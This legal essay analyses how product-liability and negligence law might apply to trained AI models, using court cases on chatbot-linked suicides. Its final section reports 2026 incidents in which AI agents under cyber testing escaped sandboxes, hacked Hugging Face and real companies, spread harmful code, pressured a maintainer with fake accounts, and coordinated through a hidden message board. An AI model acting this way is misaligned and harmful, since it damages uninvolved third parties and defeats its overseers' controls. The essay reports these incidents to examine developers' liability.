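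Hickinbottom also called Burton's division into standard and non-standard products "unnecessary and undesirable". Wilkes's lawyer had argued that the screw thread on this stem might have been sharper than on others, though still within DePuy's specification. On that argument, the stem would be non-standard and the court should ignore the benefits of the design. The judge considered this a distraction from whether the stem was safe enough. But he accepted that when a product does depart from its specification, the benefits of the normal version are unlikely to count for much. An infected bag of blood could therefore still be defective under his approach.

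Mrs Justice Andrews took a similar approach in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a group case about another hip system. The system let surgeons choose the materials for the ball and the lining of the socket, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018). The claimants had received metal for both, and complained mainly that the joint tended to shed metal debris. *Pinnacle Metal on Metal Hip Group Litigation* (2018), by Crown Office Chambers, which represented DePuy, reports that Andrews also rejected a rigid division between standard and non-standard products, though she thought it might be a useful starting point.

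DePuy won both cases, but neither overruled the blood decision. RPC's *Landmark decision in Metal-on-Metal Hip product liability litigation*, a law firm's commentary, notes that all three are first-instance rulings. The academic note *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) says that *Wilkes* rejected much of Burton's framework but offered little guidance to replace it.

A trained model is more like a hip stem than a bag of blood, because its producer has traded some qualities against others. A chatbot that refused every medical question would never give dangerous medical advice, but it would be no use to a parent whose child has a fever. Under *Wilkes*, a developer could ask the court to take that trade-off into account.

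The same flexibility can help an injured user. Burton let claimants compare a product with safer ones already on the market, but not argue about what the producer could have done differently. Under *Wilkes*, someone harmed by GPT-4o's flattery could also argue that OpenAI might have avoided it with a few more days of testing. An independent body had checked DePuy's stem against detailed European safety standards before it went on sale. Hickinbottom thought such approval, which chatbot developers usually lack, could be powerful evidence of safety.

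### American blood and the rabies vaccine

In the United States, courts and legislatures disagreed over liability for infected blood. Frances Cunningham sued an Illinois hospital, alleging that she had caught hepatitis from blood it supplied in 1960. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court held that she could rely on strict liability. The court rejected the hospital's argument that blood is not a product, comparing blood to poisonous mushrooms, whose seller is liable even if nobody has cooked, canned or otherwise treated them.

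The hospital also said that no test could have detected the virus. The court considered this irrelevant, because strict liability applies even to a seller who has taken every possible care. It noted that a shop can't inspect canned meat without opening the can, but is still liable if the meat is bad. The court ruled only that Cunningham's allegations, if true, would be enough for liability, and sent the case back for trial.

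The hospital's last argument relied on comment k of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the predecessor of the 1998 *Restatement*. Comment k covers useful products that nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injuries but protected people from a disease that was always fatal. Under the comment, such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and supplies proper directions and warnings.

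The court held that comment k covers only pure products. A properly made rabies vaccine is dangerous in itself, whereas infected blood is dangerous because it contains something that should not be there. Oldham (1972), in *Strict Product Liability*, objected that blood is also unavoidably unsafe. On this view, the hospital should have escaped liability if it showed that its supplier had taken reasonable care to select healthy donors and that the hospital had insisted on that care.

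Legislatures mostly sided with the hospitals. About 25 states had already passed laws against strict liability for blood when the court ruled. Illinois's statute took effect on July 2, 1971, according to a later Illinois Appellate Court decision. Most states eventually had such a law, known as a blood-shield statute. These laws typically treat supplying blood as a service, so a patient has to prove negligence.

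Legislators protected blood suppliers because they feared that lawsuits would threaten a supply patients depend on. AI companies could ask for similar protection, but they would have to persuade a legislature that the public needs their models as much as patients need blood. That would be harder to argue for a companion chatbot than for a model that helps doctors diagnose cancer. Even a law modeled on the blood-shield statutes would leave developers liable for negligence.

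Comment k suits a trained model better than it suits blood. The same weights produce a model's good and bad answers, so the bad ones are more like a vaccine's side effects than like a virus in a bag of blood. A developer could also truthfully say that nobody knows how to build a language model that never gives a harmful answer.

The developer would still have to meet the conditions in comment k. It would be hard to call GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 unavoidable when the previous version flattered users less. A developer that found a dangerous tendency in testing and didn't warn users would fail the warning condition. Courts have also applied comment k mainly to drugs and medical devices, where going without the product may mean death or severe illness. Few chatbot users would face comparable harm from waiting another month for a safer version.

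### Bones in the chicken

American courts came closest to accepting a defect's natural origin as a defense in cases about food. In *Mix v. Ingersoll Candy Co.* (1936), California's highest court held that a restaurant was not liable for a bone in a chicken pie. It reasoned that bones are natural to chicken, so diners should watch out for them. In a decision filed the same day, the court held that a lunch counter could be liable for a piece of glass in a serving of chow mein, since no diner expects glass.

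In *Mexicali Rose v. Superior Court* (1992), the Supreme Court of California partly abandoned this rule. Jack Clark had injured his throat on a one-inch bone in a chicken enchilada. By four votes to three, the court adopted a test of whether a customer would reasonably expect the object, but it still barred claims for strict liability and breach of warranty over objects natural to the food. Clark could sue only for negligence, which meant showing that the restaurant had prepared the enchilada carelessly.

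Illinois went further in *Jackson v. Nestlé-Beich*, a case about a piece of pecan shell in a candy. According to Open Casebook, the court replaced the old rule entirely. Under the new rule, the maker is liable if a consumer would not reasonably have expected to find the object, whether or not it is natural to an ingredient.

False statements are natural to a language model in roughly the way that bones are natural to chicken, because the text used in pretraining is full of them. Under the 1936 rule, a developer could argue that users should guard against them. Under a test based on users' expectations, liability would depend more on the kind of mistake. Most users know that a chatbot may get a date wrong, but someone with an eating disorder would not expect it to celebrate their hunger.

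Expectations also depend on how much work the seller has done. A diner expects a bone in a T-bone steak but may reasonably assume that the cook has removed the bones from the chicken in an enchilada. A model straight from pretraining is more like the steak, while ChatGPT is more like the enchilada because OpenAI fine-tunes it to be helpful and tests it for safety before releasing it to the public.

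The comparison with food is unfair to developers in one way. A cook can remove a bone without changing the rest of the dish, while retraining a model to remove one unwanted behavior may create another. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care would have to allow for that. But users are less able than diners to anticipate the dangers. People have been eating chicken for thousands of years and know roughly where the bones are, whereas most have used chatbots for only a few years.

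### Beef and other farm products

European law once distinguished between things people grow and things they manufacture. As the High Court noted in the blood case, the 1985 directive was meant to apply strict liability only to "industrially produced" goods. It exempted farm products and game unless industrial processing could have caused the defect, though countries could choose to cover them. A farmer who sold contaminated raw vegetables might therefore escape strict liability, while a factory that contaminated vegetables while canning them would not.

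The European Union abolished the exemption for farm produce in 1999, after the spread of mad cow disease had damaged public confidence in beef. Farmers there are now strictly liable for defective produce, much like manufacturers, even though they did not design the animals or crops. So a developer would gain little in Europe by arguing that its model was grown rather than built.

A model would probably not have qualified for the old exemption. The blood services conceded that producing blood was an industrial process, and training a model in a data center is at least as industrial. The European Union's current directive expressly covers software.

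Mad cow disease spread through feed that contained the remains of infected animals, and many farmers did not know what was in it. Developers are in a similar position when they train models on text that strangers wrote. But they can question a finished model as much as they like before releasing it, whereas farmers had no reliable way to test a living cow for the disease.

### Dogs and tigers

At common law, a keeper's liability for harm done by an animal traditionally depends on the kind of animal and what the keeper knew. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls a visitor, however tame it had seemed, because tigers are known to be dangerous. The keeper of a dog, horse or other domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Otherwise the victim generally has to prove negligence.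 Many American states have statutes that make dog owners liable even for a first bite.

Under the common-law rule for dogs, a developer's liability for a model's behavior would depend on what the developer knew or had reason to know. If testing revealed that a model sometimes encouraged users to hurt themselves, the developer would be strictly liable when the model did so again. If the developer neither knew of the behavior nor had reason to, an injured user would have to prove carelessness.

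That would treat known by-products more harshly than negligence law does. The owner of a dog that has bitten people is strictly liable even if the fence was good, and a developer would be liable even if its monitoring was good. But the dog rule could discourage testing, as could any rule that depends on what a developer knew. The tiger rule largely avoids this problem, because the keeper is liable whether or not they have studied the animal.

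It is unclear which rule would suit a language model better. Dogs get the milder rule because people have long lived with them and know that most are useful and safe. Most conversations with chatbots are harmless too, which favors treating models like dogs. But developers replace their models every few months, and a new version may behave differently from the last, so the public never gets such long experience with any one model.

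Neither animal acquired its temperament in much the same way as a model acquires its tendencies. A tiger's owner can build a stronger cage but can't remove the instinct to hunt. A developer helped create its model's tendencies and may be able to change them, so the case for holding the developer responsible is stronger than the case against someone who only keeps a tiger.

The animal rules apply to whoever keeps the animal, who is usually not the breeder. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers is both breeder and keeper, since it trained the model and still controls it. If the developer instead publishes the weights, a company that downloads and runs its own copy is more like someone who has bought a puppy. The animal rules would then apply to that company, and a claim against the developer would have to rest on products liability or negligence.

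## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the ChatGPT lawsuits: design defects in a trained model

Families in several American states are suing chatbot companies over suicides and mental breakdowns. Most of these suits include a claim for defective design, so they may eventually require a court to decide whether a trained model has a design. The best-known ruling, in Garcia v. Character Technologies, came in May 2025, early in a case that later settled.

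### The Character.AI ruling

Character.AI is an app for chatting with bots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. According to his mother's complaint, he talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, came to feel he was in love with one, quit his basketball team and withdrew from his family. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could come home to her right now. The bot urged him to, and moments later he shot himself.

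His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her complaint says the founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that people would read too much meaning into a model's text. The founders then left and launched their own chatbot about a year later.

Before anyone had produced evidence in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the complaint is true, so Conway made no finding about what the app did to Setzer.

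The defendants argued that the app was a service, and Florida applies strict liability only to products. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. One court had rejected a claim against the maker of a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had held that Lyft's app was a product when a plaintiff blamed it for distracting a driver, because the claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

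Conway made the same distinction, holding that the app was a product for claims about its design but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about the content of the conversations, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Her complaints about the design were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms.

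This distinction is harder to apply to a trained model. An engineer can add an age check or a reporting button without changing the model's weights. Someone also wrote code to show three dots while a character is "typing", but the model may have learned from human dialogue in its training data to make a nervous character say "Uhm". Conway could treat both mannerisms as design choices because Garcia alleged in her complaint that the company had programmed the characters this way. She did not have to decide whether learned behavior counts as design.

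She also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning could cover nearly anything a chatbot says, since every sentence it produces is possible only because of how somebody built it. Taken to its limit, the reasoning would leave little of the exception for ideas. A court that took the exception more seriously might allow a claim about a missing age check but reject one about what the character said to Setzer.

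The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. Conway let them rely on their users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a company that hands a decision to an AI tool has made any expressive choice. A developer who also uses the found-behavior argument weakens the First Amendment defense, because words that nobody chose are harder to present as expression. The two defenses are not strictly inconsistent, since people might have a right to read words that nobody meant, but they would be awkward to make to the same jury.

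On negligence, Conway held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She did not ask whether any particular message was foreseeable.

Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the other claims proceed. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to the lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). The parties settled in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death or what a safer version would have looked like, and no higher court reviewed the distinction between design and ideas. The legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) nevertheless cites the case as confirmation that courts are examining how particular features of chatbots function, an approach they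 developed for social media.

### What the complaints against OpenAI call defective

The largest group of cases is in California. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). His order was procedural. He found the cases similar enough for one judge to manage and paused them until that judge was appointed. OpenAI supported coordination, but the father of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents filed the first suit, opposed it.

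Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had asked for coordination in a petition covering eight cases. Five of the eight concern deaths, and all concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the claims. The petition says that OpenAI fostered psychological dependence through these features:

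- a persistent memory that stores intimate details about the user
- human-like mannerisms meant to convey empathy
- heightened sycophancy that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions
- an insistence on keeping conversations going over many turns
- round-the-clock availability that can take the place of human relationships

It also alleges that OpenAI released the product without reasonable safety testing or guardrails and failed to warn people about it.

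The found-behavior argument doesn't apply to some items on this list. Engineers built the memory as a feature, and OpenAI chooses to keep its service running at night, though constant availability alone is a weak candidate for a defect, since crisis lines are open at night too. OpenAI says it also specified ChatGPT's supportive manner. The long conversations could be either engineered or found. OpenAI might have rewarded them directly, or the model might have learned to end its answers with a question because raters liked that. Internal documents would probably show which happened.

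Sycophancy best tests whether the found-behavior argument can defeat a design-defect claim. The petition attributes the harms to "deliberate design choices", whereas OpenAI says the sycophancy was an unintended effect of its training changes. If OpenAI is right, the plaintiffs have misdescribed how the sycophancy arose, but they could still win. A space heater without a tip-over switch is defective even if its engineers never thought about tipping. The found-behavior argument rests on the mistaken premise that a court must find a plan behind the harmful behavior. Under the risk-utility test, the court needs only a product and a feasible way to have made it safer.

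*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 more suits in two days of October, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law, the group behind four of the private suits, expects those four to join the coordinated cases. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. A claim about false assurances largely avoids the debate over trained behavior, because people at OpenAI wrote the assurances.

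Courts have been slower to reach the merits. On April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that OpenAI had argued the family was already suing in state court, so the ruling concerned overlapping lawsuits rather than ChatGPT's design. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families there as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

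### Google's argument about changing answers

Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, manipulated Jonathan into delusions, violent planning and finally suicide (AI Law Wiki, *Gavalas v Google LLC*). On May 15, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). OpenAI has gone further in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

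A court can judge a product even if its results vary. A drug affects each patient differently, and courts can still consider how often it does harm. Google has a point that nobody can inspect a conversation before it takes place, as one might inspect a ladder, but a tester could send the same 1,000 messages from imaginary users in distress to two versions of a chatbot. If one version encouraged self-harm in 30 replies and the other in 5, the first would be more dangerous, even though nobody could say in advance which users would get those replies.

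Google's argument is stronger when combined with the line Conway drew in *Garcia* between design and ideas. If a chatbot's answers are ideas, product liability does not cover them, however well a tester can measure them. Sycophancy probably falls on the design side, because a sycophantic model praises bad work whatever ideas it contains. A plaintiff who complains about one sentence has a weaker claim, because it looks more like a complaint about a passage in a book.

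### Proving what another training run would have done

Molinari (2024), in *Algorithmic Harm and Design Defects*, sees a problem with applying design-defect standards to machine learning products. One reason to agree is that an alternative design is hard to prove. In a case about a space heater, an expert can show that adding a $3 switch would leave the rest of the heater working as before. An expert who proposes a different reward for a chatbot would have to retrain the model to be sure how it would behave, and retraining takes the developer's data and a great deal of computing power.

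In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from how little outsiders can see. Sharkey thinks product liability can encourage safer design from the outset because it focuses on the product rather than the developer's often opaque practices. This focus works well for showing that a chatbot is dangerous, which anyone with access can test, but less well for showing that the developer could have made a safer one, because most of the evidence for that is inside the company.

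Much therefore depends on what each side must prove. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, finds that about half the states have abandoned or restricted the consumer-expectations test in favor of risk-utility. In the other states, a plaintiff may be able to win without proposing an alternative design.

California, where the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits are, allows either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test in suitable cases. Under its version of the risk-utility test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A developer who says that nobody can know what another training run would have produced may therefore hurt its own case in California, though the same statement would help it in a state where the plaintiff has to prove a reasonable alternative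 design.

### Candidates for a safer chatbot

An earlier model is the easiest alternative to prove, because it already exists and both sides can test it. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the previous version would be a good alternative. But someone hurt that June was already using the restored version, so they would have to point to an older model. In one of the coordinated cases, Zane Shamblin's parents blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Their natural comparison is the model ChatGPT used before the upgrade. OpenAI could reply that the older model was worse at other things, including some that affect safety, such as getting medical facts right.

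Changing the reward would address the cause of the flattery more directly. For the April update, the obvious change is to drop the signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or to give it less weight. The plaintiffs might not need to retrain a model to support this proposal, because OpenAI tests changes separately before combining them and may have kept results from versions without the new signal. If those versions flattered people less and were otherwise about as good, they would be strong evidence of a feasible alternative.

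Additional training is harder for a plaintiff to rely on. Anthropic had to try several methods before it found one that prevented most of the blackmail in its tests. A plaintiff who proposed similar training would have to show that it was feasible when the developer released the model, not just that somebody made it work a year later.

A filter avoids many of these problems because it doesn't change the model's weights. This second program could check conversations for signs that a user is in danger, then show a crisis line, end the role-play or alert a person. It is like the guard on a meat slicer, which makes the machine safer without changing the blade.

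The harm done by a filter's mistakes depends on what the filter triggers. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in danger, and that a filter detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 people in danger and raise 999 false alarms, about eleven for each person caught. If a false alarm only puts a phone number on the screen, that is a small burden compared with a risk of death. If it calls the police, the developer has a much better reason to leave the filter out.

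A plaintiff might also argue that the developer should not have released the model. In *Emma v. Google*, filed on November 4, 2026, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl allege that Gemini, which she used on her school laptop, helped her plan her suicide. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by those lawyers, says that Google's executives knew the model they released in December 2025 was the most dangerous yet but rushed it out to gain on competitors. These allegations have not gone to trial.

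Withholding a product generally does not count as an alternative design for it. The 1998 *Restatement* makes a narrow exception for products so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell them, such as an exploding cigar. A general-purpose chatbot is too useful to qualify. The Emma plaintiffs could argue more conventionally that Google should have kept offering its previous model while it fixed the new one. In a negligence claim, a court can directly judge the decision to release the model, as it would judge a bus company's decision to send out a bus after a mechanic reported bad brakes.

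### When a fix causes another problem

Retraining can change behavior that nobody meant to change, as Betley and colleagues found with insecure code and Google found with its misplaced penalty on shortcuts. A defendant could fairly argue that a plaintiff's proposed fix might have stopped the flattery but caused a worse problem.

Under the *Restatement*, an alternative design does not count as reasonable if it would have introduced other dangers of equal or greater magnitude. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot seriously harms 40 users in every 100,000. Retraining would reduce that to 10, but would also make the chatbot refuse urgent medical questions, causing similar harm to 20 other users. The total would fall from 40 to 30, so the retrained version would be safer overall. If the refusals harmed 35 users instead, the total would rise to 45 and the retrained version would not be a reasonable alternative,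 even though it might have saved the plaintiff.

Those numbers are hard to get. An engineer can usually guess which other parts of a heater a new switch will affect, but a change to a model might have side effects anywhere, and a test detects only the effects it was designed to measure. This is the best argument for treating models differently from heaters, but it is more a reason to compare versions carefully than to give up on comparing them. Developers run broad sets of tests comparing each new version with the old one before deciding that it is good enough to sell. A company that relies on those comparisons to release a model can hardly argue that they are worthless as a plaintiff's evidence.

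Side effects can also be good, as they were when Anthropic trained its models to give ethical advice. So a defendant should have to offer some evidence that the proposed fix would have done harm elsewhere, not just point out that it might have.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Social media companies have found it harder to argue that nobody planned what users complain about. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls the verdict, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a significant precedent for thousands of similar lawsuits in the state. Engineers wrote the code that makes a page scroll forever or a video start by itself, so a plaintiff can ask who requested the feature, what they hoped it would achieve and whether anyone objected.

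The verdict gives the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases a reason to emphasize features such as memory, which engineers specified in much the same way. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims against OpenAI resemble claims that Meta settled in August.

But social media also relies on trained systems, which choose many of the posts and videos people see and learn from what each person watches. Endless scrolling would hold few teenagers' attention if the posts were dull. If specified features and trained recommendations work together to keep people watching, Meta's products and ChatGPT differ only in degree. Much more of a chatbot's behavior is learned, since almost every word comes from the trained model.

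The verdict is also a limited precedent for design-defect claims, because the jury found negligence. The jury judged how carefully the companies had behaved, and negligence does not require their platforms to be products. SCOCAblog was still urging California's courts to hold that platform features are products under product liability law.

### Could the Model Spec be a blueprint?

A plaintiff might try to avoid proposing an alternative design by claiming a manufacturing defect, as someone hurt by a cracked ladder rung could. Such a claim requires showing that the product departed from its intended design. A model's weights contain no blueprint that a court could read, but OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. If the Model Spec, which discouraged sycophancy, describes the intended design, then GPT-4o departed from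 that design when it celebrated a user's hunger.

Every copy of GPT-4o had the same weights, but this is not a fatal objection, because a factory that used the wrong alloy for a whole year would make a year's worth of ladders that departed from the blueprint. A more serious difficulty is that a blueprint specifies what to build, while the Model Spec mostly describes results. A worker can exactly follow an instruction to use steel 3 millimeters thick, but no known training method achieves a goal like "Don't flatter the user" every time.

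Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that if courts ignore this difference, they will impose a "perfection tax" on AI safety measures. Geistfeld is the lead drafter of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The institute's 1998 *Restatement* defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design. A carmaker intends an airbag to open when its sensors register certain physical triggers, so an airbag that works as specified has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. But developers usually state an AI safety measure as a goal, such as filtering out harmful content. Every harmful answer that gets through is then a departure from what the developer intended, even if the filter is very good and the failure was unavoidable.

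Strict liability for manufacturing defects demands perfection, in a sense. A company that makes 10,000 ladders has to pay for the fall if one has a cracked rung, and few people find that unjust. Applying the same rule to AI models is more troubling because a developer could avoid liability by promising less. A company that published detailed rules for its chatbot would be strictly liable whenever the chatbot broke them, while a plaintiff suing a company that published none would have no intended behavior to cite. Developers would soon write vaguer rules or keep them private. They might also set lower standards for their models so that fewer answers fell short.

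The documents can also contain conflicting aims. A developer may want its chatbot to be supportive, honest and respectful of the user's choices, but the chatbot can't always be all three to the same extent when a user is proud of a dangerous diet. A court that treated the document as a blueprint would have to decide which aim the developer meant to take priority, and would end up doing much the same balancing as in a design-defect case.

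Geistfeld would return to what he sees as the original meaning of strict liability in the 1965 *Restatement*, under which a product would be defective if it malfunctioned in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations. Users who had been adequately warned of a chatbot's inherent dangers would not expect it to be free of risk, so a harmful answer would not automatically be a malfunction. This removes the penalty for setting safety goals, but much then depends on the warning. A parent told only that a chatbot can make mistakes might expect it to get a date wrong, but would not expect a character to encourage a lonely 14-year-old to come home to it. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers.

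The Model Spec could still help a plaintiff under a consumer-expectations test, because publishing high standards for a chatbot gives people a reason to rely on them. It is also evidence of what OpenAI knew. The company could not easily claim that it had never considered sycophancy a problem when its own rules told the model to avoid it. Neither use makes OpenAI liable for every answer that breaks the rules, so companies would have less reason to stop writing such rules.

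## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents: negligence when behavior was not foreseen

Most plaintiffs in the chatbot lawsuits had used the product or lost a relative who had. During security tests in 2026, AI agents got into the computer systems of organizations that had no connection to the agents, though nobody at the companies running the tests wanted this. These intrusions are a good test of the negligence version of the found-behavior argument, which holds that a developer can't be careless about behavior it could not foresee.

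### Tests that reached real systems

Developers test a model's hacking ability to learn what safeguards it will need. In a typical test, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from another machine. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop the public version from hacking, because otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards. Many tests run in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world.

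OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the company's agents escaped their sandbox and reached the internet. While looking for solutions to their test, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of this. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, but the test may have encouraged it. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, although the agents were not supposed to be able to communicate.

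OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs turned up three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but Anthropic had misunderstood its testing partner, Irregular, and the connection was open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional one in the exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

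The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time, and that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Negligence requires damage, so the maintainer would probably have no claim.

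### A prototype on the test track

Products liability may not cover any of these intrusions. It applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI had not supplied its research model to Hugging Face or anybody else. Some of the Claude models were on the market, but Anthropic was using them itself in its own tests. Ramakrishnan says products liability has limited scope when a developer uses a model internally, stores its weights, publishes them or gives selected outsiders private access.

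Hugging Face is in much the same position as a pedestrian hit by a prototype car that rolled off the carmaker's test track. Bystanders can sue over a defective product, as when a car with bad brakes hits someone. But the carmaker hasn't sold the prototype, so the pedestrian would normally sue for negligence, complaining about the missing fence or the engineer who forgot the handbrake.

### How much of an accident must a developer foresee?

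Negligence law usually asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Suppose a roofer leaves loose tiles at the edge of a roof above a busy sidewalk, and a seagull lands on one, which falls and breaks a pedestrian's collarbone. The roofer could still be negligent without having foreseen the seagull, because a reasonable person would have foreseen that a loose tile might fall on somebody. The answer might be different if the tile set off a forgotten box of fireworks that burned down a shop, because fire is not the kind of harm that makes loose tiles dangerous.

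The second premise of the negligence argument, that nobody can predict a model's future behavior from its weights, is true. It means that a developer can't predict exactly how a harm will come about, but the developer may still be able to foresee the general kind of harm.

As with ChatGPT's reply about hunger, each side would describe the risk in the way that suits it. A plaintiff would prefer "an AI system might do damage," which is broad enough to make developers answerable for almost anything. A developer would prefer "agents will leave each other notes and use them to plan a break-in at Hugging Face," which is too specific for any defendant to have foreseen. A fairer description is that a capable agent, told to hack something and unable to succeed within the rules, may attack something outside the exercise.

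OpenAI had good reason to expect harm of that kind. Researchers have known for years that models trained by reward exploit loopholes, and OpenAI illustrates its own account with an old boat-racing game in which the agent kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course. OpenAI's technical report also says the sandbox's network controls were there partly to prevent unauthorized connections to the outside, so the company can't easily claim that it never considered the danger.

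Anthropic's September assessment identifies two faults in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness. The company had described milder forms of both in earlier published reports on its models. For example, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to join a price-fixing scheme in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But nothing in Anthropic's pre-release checks indicated behavior this severe. A plaintiff would also have to show what Anthropic knew by the date of each incident, the earliest of which was in January.

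Still, having expected milder harm is usually a weak defense. If a kind of harm was foreseeable, negligence law generally makes a careless defendant pay for all of it, even if it was worse than anyone expected.

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic could also say that the incidents were very rare, but a company that carries out 141,000 runs should expect an event that rare to happen several times.

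The easiest danger for Anthropic to foresee was that of running a hacking test with an open internet connection, which is risky however the model was trained. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A plaintiff could base a negligence case entirely on those omissions, without proving anything about the model's weights.

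### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's position is harder to defend because its staff had already seen agents misbehave. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

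A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they had been misusing. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' access, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, the agents got back on the internet by another route, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

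Training does seem to have produced the tendency. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training had then reinforced this behavior, though nobody had asked for it. But people decided to let the test continue on June 27 and to start testing again on July 7, and a court can judge both decisions by ordinary negligence standards.

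OpenAI would have a serious defense. It had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by using software flaws that nobody knew about. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their ignorance may not help OpenAI much, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If one team knew and the people in charge did not, a plaintiff could argue that failing to tell them was itself careless.

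OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used this precaution on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. Extending an existing system to the riskiest tests sounds like a small burden. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it said this after using hindsight to improve them, so the claim does not prove that the July version would have worked as well.

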